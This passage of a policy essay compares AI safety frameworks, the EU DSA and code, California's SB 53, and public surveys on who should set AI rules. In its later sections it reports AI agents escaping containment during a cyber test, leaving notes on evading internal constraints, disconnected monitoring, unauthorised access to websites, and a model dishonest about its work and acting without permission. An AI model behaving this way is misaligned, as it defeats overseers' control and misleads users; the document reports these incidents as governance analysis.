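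The European Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and most of their first reports became public in November 2024. In 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of campaign and research organisations, reviewed these reports. It found that the platforms wrote mainly about harmful material that users post, and much less about risks from their own design, such as the systems that choose what people see next. It also found little data showing that safeguards worked, and little sign that the companies had consulted the people at risk.

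This fits the critics' account well. A platform that blames its users' posts can respond with more moderation, but if it blames its recommendation system, it may have to change what keeps people watching. The evidence has limits, because the reviewers were campaigners with views of their own, companies can remove confidential material before publication, and a company can do good work but report it poorly. Since the duty reached all the largest services at around the same time, nobody can compare them with similar services not subject to it, as Bennear did with factories.

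Results were clearer when the Commission intervened. In April 2024 TikTok launched a scheme in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first submitting the risk assessment that the DSA requires for such a feature. The Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok withdrew it within days, and that August made a binding commitment not to bring it back to the EU. The duty to assess gave the Commission legal grounds to act, but TikTok probably withdrew the scheme more because of the threat of suspension than because of any reflection of its own.

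In July 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that the shopping platform Temu had relied on general information about the industry instead of examining its own marketplace. The Commission had gathered its own evidence through a mystery shopping exercise, in which testers bought goods such as baby toys and small electronics and found that many broke EU rules. Temu could not easily argue about values, because product safety law already defined what counted as an illegal toy.

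The DSA is a closer comparison for AI developers than pollution law, since the Commission enforces both the DSA and the AI rules, and both rely on companies' own assessments. But anyone can check a platform by buying a toy or scrolling through a video feed, while the AI Office needs access and expertise to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. The AI Office also has no equivalent of toy safety law to define which results are unacceptable.

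### Why the results differ

| Duty | Did the law set a goal? | Could outsiders measure the harm? | Who checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution planning | Yes, less use of toxic chemicals, but no level for each firm | Largely, in pounds released | A certified planner |
| US anti-discrimination law | Yes, but loosely defined | With difficulty | Courts, if a worker sued |
| New York City audits | A measure, but no minimum result | Yes, if the employer published | An auditor hired by the employer, and the city after complaints |
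| DSA risk assessments | A list of harms, but no level | For some harms | A paid auditor and the Commission |

A goal set by law seems to matter most. The pollution laws did not specify how far a plant had to cut its releases, but no firm could sensibly define a clean environment in a way that allowed it to release more solvent. Statewide goals may also have helped, since recorded toxic releases fell further in states that adopted them, even though these states generally had no penalties for missing them. Employers had more room to redefine discrimination, because people disagreed about what it was and the law did not settle the disagreement.

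Measurement helps once there is a goal. New York could calculate impact ratios to two decimal places, but the law set no minimum, so the figure had no legal consequence under that law. Outside checks also need a standard. An auditor can confirm that the ratio is 0.4, and the Commission could show that Temu's toys were illegal, but neither could have decided alone what the limit should be.

Bennear's result therefore answers the critics only in part. It shows that a duty to plan can move firms in a direction the public has already chosen, but the firms still decided how far to go. A defender can fairly use it to argue that Article 9 will lead developers to find and remove errors that nobody wants. It is not evidence that they will reduce errors to the rate the public would choose, or pick the fairness measure applicants would prefer.

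For catastrophic risks, the older studies offer even less guidance. The US Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* points out that the effect of a safety rule is hard to assess when the disasters it should prevent are already rare. Bennear had thousands of plants reporting every year, whereas researchers studying frontier developers will have only a handful of companies and may have no catastrophes to count. They will also struggle to find a comparison group, because all the leading developers do business in California and most also do business in the EU.

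The National Academies note that regulators of dangerous industries usually combine planning duties with specific rules about known sources of danger, and that regulators must consider whether they can audit and inspect firms well enough to make flexible rules work. SB 53 has almost no specific rules of this kind and no routine inspections. Until someone finds a better measure, researchers will have to judge AI developers largely by the limits the developers write down and by whether they keep to them when a rival gets ahead.

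## What developers have done with the discretion

Some developers wrote limits for themselves before any law required them to. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies have since revised their documents several times. These revisions, tests of the models, and two episodes from 2026 give a fair idea of how developers use the discretion the law leaves them.

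### Five safety frameworks

In their 2025 frameworks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all plan for the possibility that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They agree less about other harms.

| Developer and version | Severe harms it tracks | What marks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Two levels of capability, High and Critical |
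| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI that does AI research | Levels of capability, each tied to a set of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The same weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, models that evade oversight | "Critical capability levels" for each harm |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Whether the model would uniquely enable a listed disaster |
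| xAI, August 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control | Scores on named tests |

None of the five tracks discrimination or loss of privacy as a severe risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the selection most clearly. It gives five criteria for tracking a risk, which must be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Biased hiring fails at least the "net new" criterion, because employers discriminated long before AI. The "measurable" criterion excludes harms that are hard to test for, however serious they are. These criteria are a sensible way to direct a small safety team, but OpenAI chose them, and they determine which harms count.

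xAI stated its limits as numbers. Its August 2025 framework allowed a release if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. The model also had to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. A limit this precise is easy to criticise, since a model that lied 49% of the time under pressure would have passed.

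Developers also have discretion over capability levels, because whether a model reaches one depends on what they compare it with. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of making a known virus with the tools of 2021, 10% with last year's chatbots and 11% with a new model. The new model adds nine percentage points over the 2021 tools but only one over last year's chatbots. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for SB 53 and the EU code, measures a model's help to novices against the tools of 2021. Meta considers what a model would uniquely enable, so it could argue that a model adds little if a rival's product already gives the same help. OpenAI's baseline is more cautious because the danger added by earlier models still counts when a new one is assessed.

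Developers must also decide what happens when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the company had not yet worked out what the Critical safeguards would be. In August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began another revision of the framework after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test. In September OpenAI described safeguards for models with such advanced cyber capabilities, including a way to quickly detect and contain a model's unauthorised actions. The company therefore settled much of its response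 only when it had models that needed it, by which time it knew much more about the danger but also had a valuable product waiting.

At OpenAI, a group of safety managers reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The company says it "may" seek outside advice. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* rules out deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but the published text does not define these levels beyond the tiers of capability. It calls the decision about whether a model has reached a tier a "holistic judgment". The published text is a summary of what OpenAI gives the EU's AI Office, so the full version may be more exact.

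Some developers also reserve the right to relax their limits if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. These are serious conditions, although OpenAI would judge whether it had met them. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. It argued that a pause by one careful company could leave the lead to less careful ones. That may well be true, and signatory B faced the same pressure in the earlier example.

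### The removal of persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion. A model at the highest risk level for persuasion could produce content that would convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The company promised not to release a model that scored above "medium" on any of the four after safeguards, so a high persuasion score could in principle have stopped a launch. GPT-4o, the company's main model of 2024, scored higher on persuasion than on the other three risks.

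On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It did not even keep it among the "research categories", a second list of risks that did not yet meet the criteria for tracking but that the company still meant to study. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change as the end of mass manipulation's status as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in three other ways:

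- through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave
- by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying
- by investigating misuse, including covert influence campaigns

OpenAI's announcement does not specify which of the five criteria persuasion failed to meet. The last seems most likely, since propaganda usually works slowly and people can sometimes be talked out of beliefs they got from it.

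There is a reasonable argument for removing persuasion from the framework. A single persuasive message is often harmless, and a test before release cannot easily distinguish a propagandist from a charity writing an appeal. The evidence of a covert campaign is mostly in the pattern of accounts and posts, which investigators can see only after release. But by then millions of people may have read the posts, and an election cannot usually be held again. While persuasion was a tracked category, a high score could also delay the company's release of a product, whereas a usage policy only affects what customers may do with it.

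Three months later, the final EU code put harmful manipulation on its compulsory list, and OpenAI signed the code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, covers manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI wrote the document expressly to meet its legal duties, so it is the clearest sign that one of the three rules changed a developer's list of harms.

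The change was limited. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so it now has one list of risks for the law and another of its own. Even in the legal document, OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. It estimates the probability and severity of those three, but it is "still in the early stages" of finding a way to assess manipulation. It sets out three tiers of capability for each of the others and none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and again prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

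The code's Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks. If the full version sent to the AI Office also lacks a tier for manipulation, OpenAI appears to fall short of the code. The Office could point out the missing tier without arguing about how much manipulation is acceptable.

OpenAI also defined the risk in its own words. The code refers to the distortion of "behaviour or beliefs", but OpenAI's definition mentions only behaviour. Its examples are organised campaigns such as election interference. A chatbot that nudged millions of users towards its developer's preferred policy, with no campaign behind it, would fit the code's wording more easily than OpenAI's examples.

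Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added a critical capability level for models with powerful abilities to manipulate people (Google DeepMind, 2025). This weakens the argument that manipulation is too new a subject for a threshold, though a threshold in words is easier to write than one that a test can measure. Google had signed the code, and the addition came two months after the final version. But Google DeepMind credited work with outside experts and lessons from earlier versions of its framework, so it is unclear whether the code prompted the change.

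### Model specifications and the user's autonomy

The Model Spec, which now includes part of the work on persuasion, also covers how a model should treat users who want to take risks with their own lives. People disagree about this, and the law mostly doesn't address it.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, OpenAI organised its guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Within boundaries the company sets, a model should serve what people value, and their instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of that. The other values include human agency and minimising harm. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to weigh a person's welfare against their autonomy. If a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Claude should generally lean towards autonomy.

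An experienced climber who wants help planning a climb without ropes would probably get it under either OpenAI's or Anthropic's document. OpenAI's reasoning starts from the climber's request, while Anthropic's starts from two conflicting considerations and favours one.

The case is harder when a user who asked for help to stop gambling last month now wants advice on a betting system. OpenAI's word "ordinarily" would let a model treat the earlier request as the better guide to what the user values. Under Anthropic's document, Claude could reach the same result by giving more weight to the user's long-term welfare. A careful reader of either document could also conclude that the model should help, since the user is an adult and betting is legal.

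No rule required either company's answer. Article 9 does not cover a general chatbot that discusses climbing or betting, and neither the code's Measure 7.1 nor SB 53 prescribes a model's principles. A company could replace respect for autonomy with strict paternalism without breaking any of the three, as long as the change did not affect a systemic or catastrophic risk.

In October, OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, arguing that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions do not cover. That is probably right, since no document could foresee every request. But it means more of the models' behaviour depends on training, which outsiders cannot inspect.

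### How much a written specification leaves open

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tried to measure this gap. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios, each of which forced a model to put one value ahead of another. For example, a user might ask how to charge higher prices in some districts than in others, which sets a business's interests against fairness to its customers. The researchers collected answers from twelve leading models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored the answers by the values they favoured. The models differed sharply in more than 70,000 of the scenarios.

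The study also compared answers from OpenAI's models with OpenAI's specification. Violations were 5 to 13 times as common in the scenarios where the twelve models disagreed most as in ordinary scenarios. The study attributes the problem to the specification as well as to the models. Some principles contradicted each other, some passages were open to several readings, and sometimes the document was too coarse to distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one.

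The models also had consistent preferences among values, and these differed between companies even where the training had similar aims. Developers therefore make some value choices without writing them down, and perhaps without noticing.

The figures do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to produce conflict. They also used AI models to judge whether an answer broke the specification, and these models make mistakes.

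A second study, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl et al., 2025), looked at the people whose preferences developers use in training. In a common method, annotators read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer trains a second system, called a reward model, to predict their choices, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Buyl and colleagues define "alignment discretion" as the room annotators have to decide which answer is better under the developer's principles.

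Suppose the principles are to be helpful, to respect privacy and to avoid insults, and a user asks for the home address of a rude neighbour. One answer politely gives the address, and the other politely refuses. The first is more helpful but the second better protects privacy, so the annotator has to decide which principle matters more. If one answer were better on every principle, picking the other would be arbitrary. Buyl and colleagues developed measures of how often principles leave the choice open, which principles annotators put first, and how often annotators reject the answer that every principle supports.

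They applied these measures to two public preference datasets, Anthropic's hh-rlhf and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. They found that annotators had what they considered excessive discretion, and that the annotators' choices implied a ranking of principles that nobody had stated. Reward models could reproduce the annotators' priorities quite closely, but the finished chatbots did so less reliably. A value choice can therefore change again between the annotators and the product.

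Buyl and colleagues compare annotators with judges, who also apply abstract principles to particular cases. But unlike a judge, an annotator usually just clicks on one of two answers and moves on to the next pair.

Both studies are from 2025. The twelve models in the first are older than the 2026 models, and the study does not seem to have been repeated with newer ones. The second used public data, which may differ from companies' private data. Developers also now get many of their comparisons from AI systems instead of people. Better models may follow a specification more closely, but that would not help where two of its principles conflict. The AI Office could read a specification it received under the code and still not know how the model would behave in contested cases.

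### The alleged breach of SB 53

Where a developer's document does contain a firm promise, California can enforce it. The first public test came in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, and involved OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. In its safety report, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating, although the company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Under the Preparedness Framework, the rating triggered safeguards against misuse by customers and against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research.

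The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the second kind of safeguard. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the additional safeguards were needed only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute.

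Whether the model had this autonomy was also disputed. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the public rankings for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

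The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding or penalty on this allegation appears to have become public since, and a court could plausibly accept OpenAI's reading.

The dispute reveals a weakness in a law that enforces companies' own promises. OpenAI wrote the sentence, interpreted it and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. Courts often interpret an unclear contract clause against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible breach embarrassing because the law requires so little.

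OpenAI has since changed which document has legal force. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is designated as the company's framework under SB 53 and describes the older Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. The newer text does not repeat the promise at the centre of the dispute, but commits the company to "appropriate" safeguards, adapted to a model's capability. There may be a good reason to separate legal duties from voluntary ones, and a false public statement about following the older document could still break the law. But a prosecutor bringing the Midas Project's case over a newer model would have a less definite promise to enforce.

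State officials reacted more openly to the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models carried out more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED. In August a group of state attorneys general sent the company the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which cites press reports that an AI agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that earlier tests had found monitoring systems disconnected. The letter warns that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection law. Such laws long predate SB 53 and do not depend on what a company has promised in a safety framework.

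Later that month OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) thought the request might partly reflect a wish to prevent catastrophe, but could also protect the company's lead by hindering its competitors.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

A month later OpenAI gave up a product because of its own safety tests. It had planned to launch the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

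The model OpenAI decided not to release was also worse than its predecessor in two respects, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI decided to concentrate on the safety of later models, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

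Defenders of flexible rules can fairly cite this case. A company with strong commercial reasons to launch its product held it back after its own assessment found faults that no legislator had thought to list. A prescriptive law from 2024 would probably not have mentioned an AI agent that fails to ask permission.

But the company also set the bar itself. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Jain as saying OpenAI has "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment", which outsiders cannot check. The loss-of-control tiers in the company's legal framework measure what a model can do, such as evading detection, and do not set a maximum rate of dishonesty towards users. Different managers could probably have released the same model and argued, with some justification, that they had followed the framework.

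The case also cannot show whether the laws influenced the decision. As a signatory of the EU code, OpenAI had promised to withhold a model whose systemic risks it found unacceptable, and that promise may have influenced the decision. But the company was also under other pressures. It had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and it had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Its president was due at a White House meeting of AI executives the next day, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls for the industry to slow down. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the cancellation, proposed requiring developers to document a structured safety argument before continuing any advanced training run of the type OpenAI had paused in August. Neither SB 53 nor Article 9 requires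 this.

Developers have also held models back without any such law. In 2019 OpenAI kept the full version of its language model GPT-2 from the public for about nine months because it feared misuse. In 2026, SB 53 would have let the company release GPT-6.1 Astra with the same poor test results if it reported them truthfully and they exceeded no limit in its framework.

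## What the public thinks and who it wants to decide

OpenAI decided how safe GPT-6.1 Astra had to be. Critics of letting developers make such decisions assume that people want someone else to make them, while defenders assume that people disagree too deeply about values for a public body to decide for everyone. Both assumptions are partly empirical, and surveys and organised discussions since 2023 provide some evidence on each.

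### Rules written by a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in AI, asked 1,002 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could then add their own. They cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and entries they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

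Participants agreed about most of the statements. On the median statement, one side led the other by 75 percentage points, as when 85% agree and 10% disagree. To check whether agreement crossed factions, the researchers used an algorithm to sort participants into two groups by how they voted. They then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. The median score was 0.70, close to the 0.72 a statement would get with 85% support in both groups. A statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.57.

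The highest-scoring statements became a "public constitution" of 75 principles, published by Anthropic (2023). About half of its ideas also appeared in the constitution Anthropic had written for Claude.

The two groups split over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, or individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* gives both statements, which the organisers had written to start the discussion, as examples that failed for lack of consensus. So reasonable pluralism does extend to chatbots, at least on questions this broad.

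The agreement on other statements is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the winning principles are very vague. One is that the model should choose the response "that has the most good qualities". Nobody would oppose this, and it rules out almost nothing. Other principles can conflict, as helpfulness and privacy sometimes do, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

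The organisers also limited the sample to people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because others had sent in confused statements during trials.

Anthropic trained one small test model on the public's principles and another on its own. The first showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and was about as capable. But this was a research project, and Anthropic had not promised to use the result in its products. Anthropic's staff wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026), with comments from outside reviewers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in California Law Review Online, objects that such a thorough company document makes questions look settled when the public should still be debating them.

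### Judgements on particular answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) later asked people about actual answers instead of general principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to at least five difficult requests. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's model specification. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

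The 80% measures how often people agreed with OpenAI's document, as one of OpenAI's models interpreted it, not how often they agreed with each other. If the figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would score 50%. OpenAI also chose the requests, and all the participants could read English. Still, the gaps appeared where people's religion and politics are most likely to matter.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the rankings suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It considered dangers that the participants had not been asked to weigh, such as whether a more permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. That is a fair reason to overrule them, but OpenAI judged its own reasons and did not check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

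People can sometimes agree on how a chatbot should handle a dispute without settling the dispute. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), researchers had members of the US public develop guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccines and wars. Between 75% and 81% supported the finished guidelines, and support was at least 70% across the parties and demographic groups. The process could be run with more than 1,500 people in two weeks for about $10,000, so cost is a poor reason not to consult the public. However, someone who supports a set of guidelines overall may still dislike parts of it.

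The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes a similar result from 2025, when about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives discussed what would make an AI politically biased. The organisers found more than 70% consensus across the political groups. A government that wants neutral chatbots could use a process like this instead of having officials define neutrality.

### Agreement on principles, disagreement on priorities

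Almost everyone agrees with a good principle when they don't have to give anything up for it. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers of an open Swiss language model surveyed 163 residents of Switzerland about 11 principles for chatbots. Average agreement was 97.3%, excluding people who were neutral or unsure. Even the least popular principle, on respecting the limits of licensed professions, had 92.6% agreement.

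*AI-Ethics by Design* (2021), a German study, had people weigh ethical principles against each other. Respondents read about a system for detecting tax fraud, then rated how much they liked eight versions of it, each of which satisfied some of seven principles but not others. According to *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), the principles came out equally important overall, but people had different profiles of preferences. An average can hide such differences. If half the population cared only about privacy and the other half only about fairness, the two principles would score the same, and no system that sacrificed either would satisfy everyone.

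Discussion can also change what people will accept. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India read balanced briefing papers, questioned experts and talked in small groups about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier tasks if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to adapt to different cultures by asking users about their norms rather than guessing.

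Six companies, including Microsoft and Meta, took part in that forum. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls public consultation an important step but does not commit the company to any of the findings.

The Collective Intelligence Project has held the broadest discussions, in about 70 countries. Its review of 2025 reports more than 10,000 participants, while its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports more than 6,000. Across cultures, people wanted AI systems to explain themselves and wanted a way to challenge decisions, but other preferences differed by region and experience.

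This evidence gives the defenders' premise less support than their argument needs. People agree on a good deal, including how an AI should handle some politically divisive subjects, and a law requiring what they agree on would hardly impose one group's outlook on everyone else. People disagree more when values compete, which is also where the rules leave developers the most room. But none of these exercises covered how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject, or what yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is tolerable, so they don't show how far apart people are on acceptable risk.

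### Who should make the rules

Poll results on who should have authority over AI vary with the alternatives respondents are offered. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey about who should create the rules for AI companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* covers a June 2026 poll of 1,690 adults. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February poll of 1,976 adults, taken during a dispute over whether Anthropic could refuse some military uses of its models.

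| Poll of US adults | What it asked | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Who should create rules for companies developing AI (more than one answer allowed) | 54% | 53% for companies working together, 16% for each company by itself |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Who should generally have the final say when government and AI companies disagree over safety | 49% | 16% |
| ITIF, February 2026 | Whether tech companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, "even if the government disagrees" | Not offered as an answer | 67% |

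The Gallup figures partly fit the critics' premise. Under SB 53 each company writes its own framework, and only 16% thought each company should be allowed to create its own rules. But shared industry rules were as popular as government ones. Most (72%) wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for each company. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Such standards would set limits from outside the company, although the word "independent" leaves open who would write them.

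In the Verasight and ITIF polls, people gave the government the last word in June but said companies should stand up to it in February, probably because the two questions brought different situations to mind. A dispute "over safety" suggests a company that wants to release something dangerous. The February poll also asked about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, where the company was the more cautious side. Many people may support whichever side is more careful. Verasight also found that 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk, while 35% were unsure who should have the final say in a disagreement.

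The largest comparison across countries found only a slight preference for government over technology firms as the developer of AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal named either government authorities or technology firms as "the actors developing the proposed regulation." Proposals also differed in whether they aimed for safety or innovation and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

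People chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points but government over firms by only about 3, which means they chose the government proposal roughly 51 or 52 times in 100. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government, people in Brazil leaned slightly towards firms, and those in India and South Africa had no significant preference. Respondents also rated company-written regulation above the midpoint of the scale.

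Respondents showed no clear preference for whether government or firms should write the rules for AI in the workplace. This complicates the argument of critics, who often use hiring tools as their example. But the survey had no question specifically about hiring, and a worker thinking about shift-scheduling software may answer differently from an applicant whom software has just rejected. Respondents also could not choose experts, employees or the public to write the rules.

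None of these polls included a question about who should decide what fairness means or who should write a model's specification. Verasight's question about the final say on safety comes closest to covering who should set the acceptable level of risk. The critics' premise therefore has reasonable support in the United States on safety, but much less on a chatbot's everyday behaviour.

### Trust and pace

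Many Americans want the government involved in AI but do not trust it to make the decisions. Anthropic (2026) published a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans, conducted in late 2025, in which 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. When asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 20% trusted the federal government, 15% trusted AI companies, and 43% trusted independent experts.

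Trust figures also depend heavily on the survey. *AI Governance*, by fathomai, reported that 61% of Americans trusted tech companies to govern AI and 51% trusted federal agencies. The 46-point difference between surveys in trust in companies is far too big to be sampling error. It probably comes from the wording, or from how each survey counted people who trusted an institution only somewhat.

Party politics also affects trust. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found in February 2026 that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. At about the same time, 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*. Their doubts about the government evidently did not persuade them to leave AI to the companies.

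*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports on a RAND survey that asked 2,000 US adults in spring 2025 about advanced AI systems: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The most common single answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. The question was about who should run the systems, so the answers don't show who people want to set limits on them. Someone could want a company to run a model within limits set by a legislature.

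Poll answers about the speed of AI development are even weaker evidence of who the public thinks should decide. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that figure from an AP-NORC poll, but a person who wants slower development might want Congress, the courts or the companies to slow it.

### What a majority cannot settle

Even clear majority support in a poll would not show that an arrangement was legitimate. In the Collective Intelligence Project's discussions, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. Few critics of developers' power would accept this as a reason to let a company's model govern a town. A poll also cannot show that a majority's decision meets Rawls's conditions for legitimacy.

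*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a related objection to the public constitution, that it amounts to "a kind of rule by the majority". Multiplying support across groups gives some protection, because a group that strongly objects can keep a principle out. But the algorithm found only two groups. If 3% of the people in each belonged to a small religion and all of them objected to a principle, the principle could still score as high as 0.94. Courts protect minorities of that size through rights that do not depend on a vote.

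The polls also leave out many of the people these decisions affect. Most polls on who should decide cover only Americans, and Germany was the only EU country in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. A legislature in California or Brussels can claim a mandate from its own voters, but not from people abroad who share the risk.
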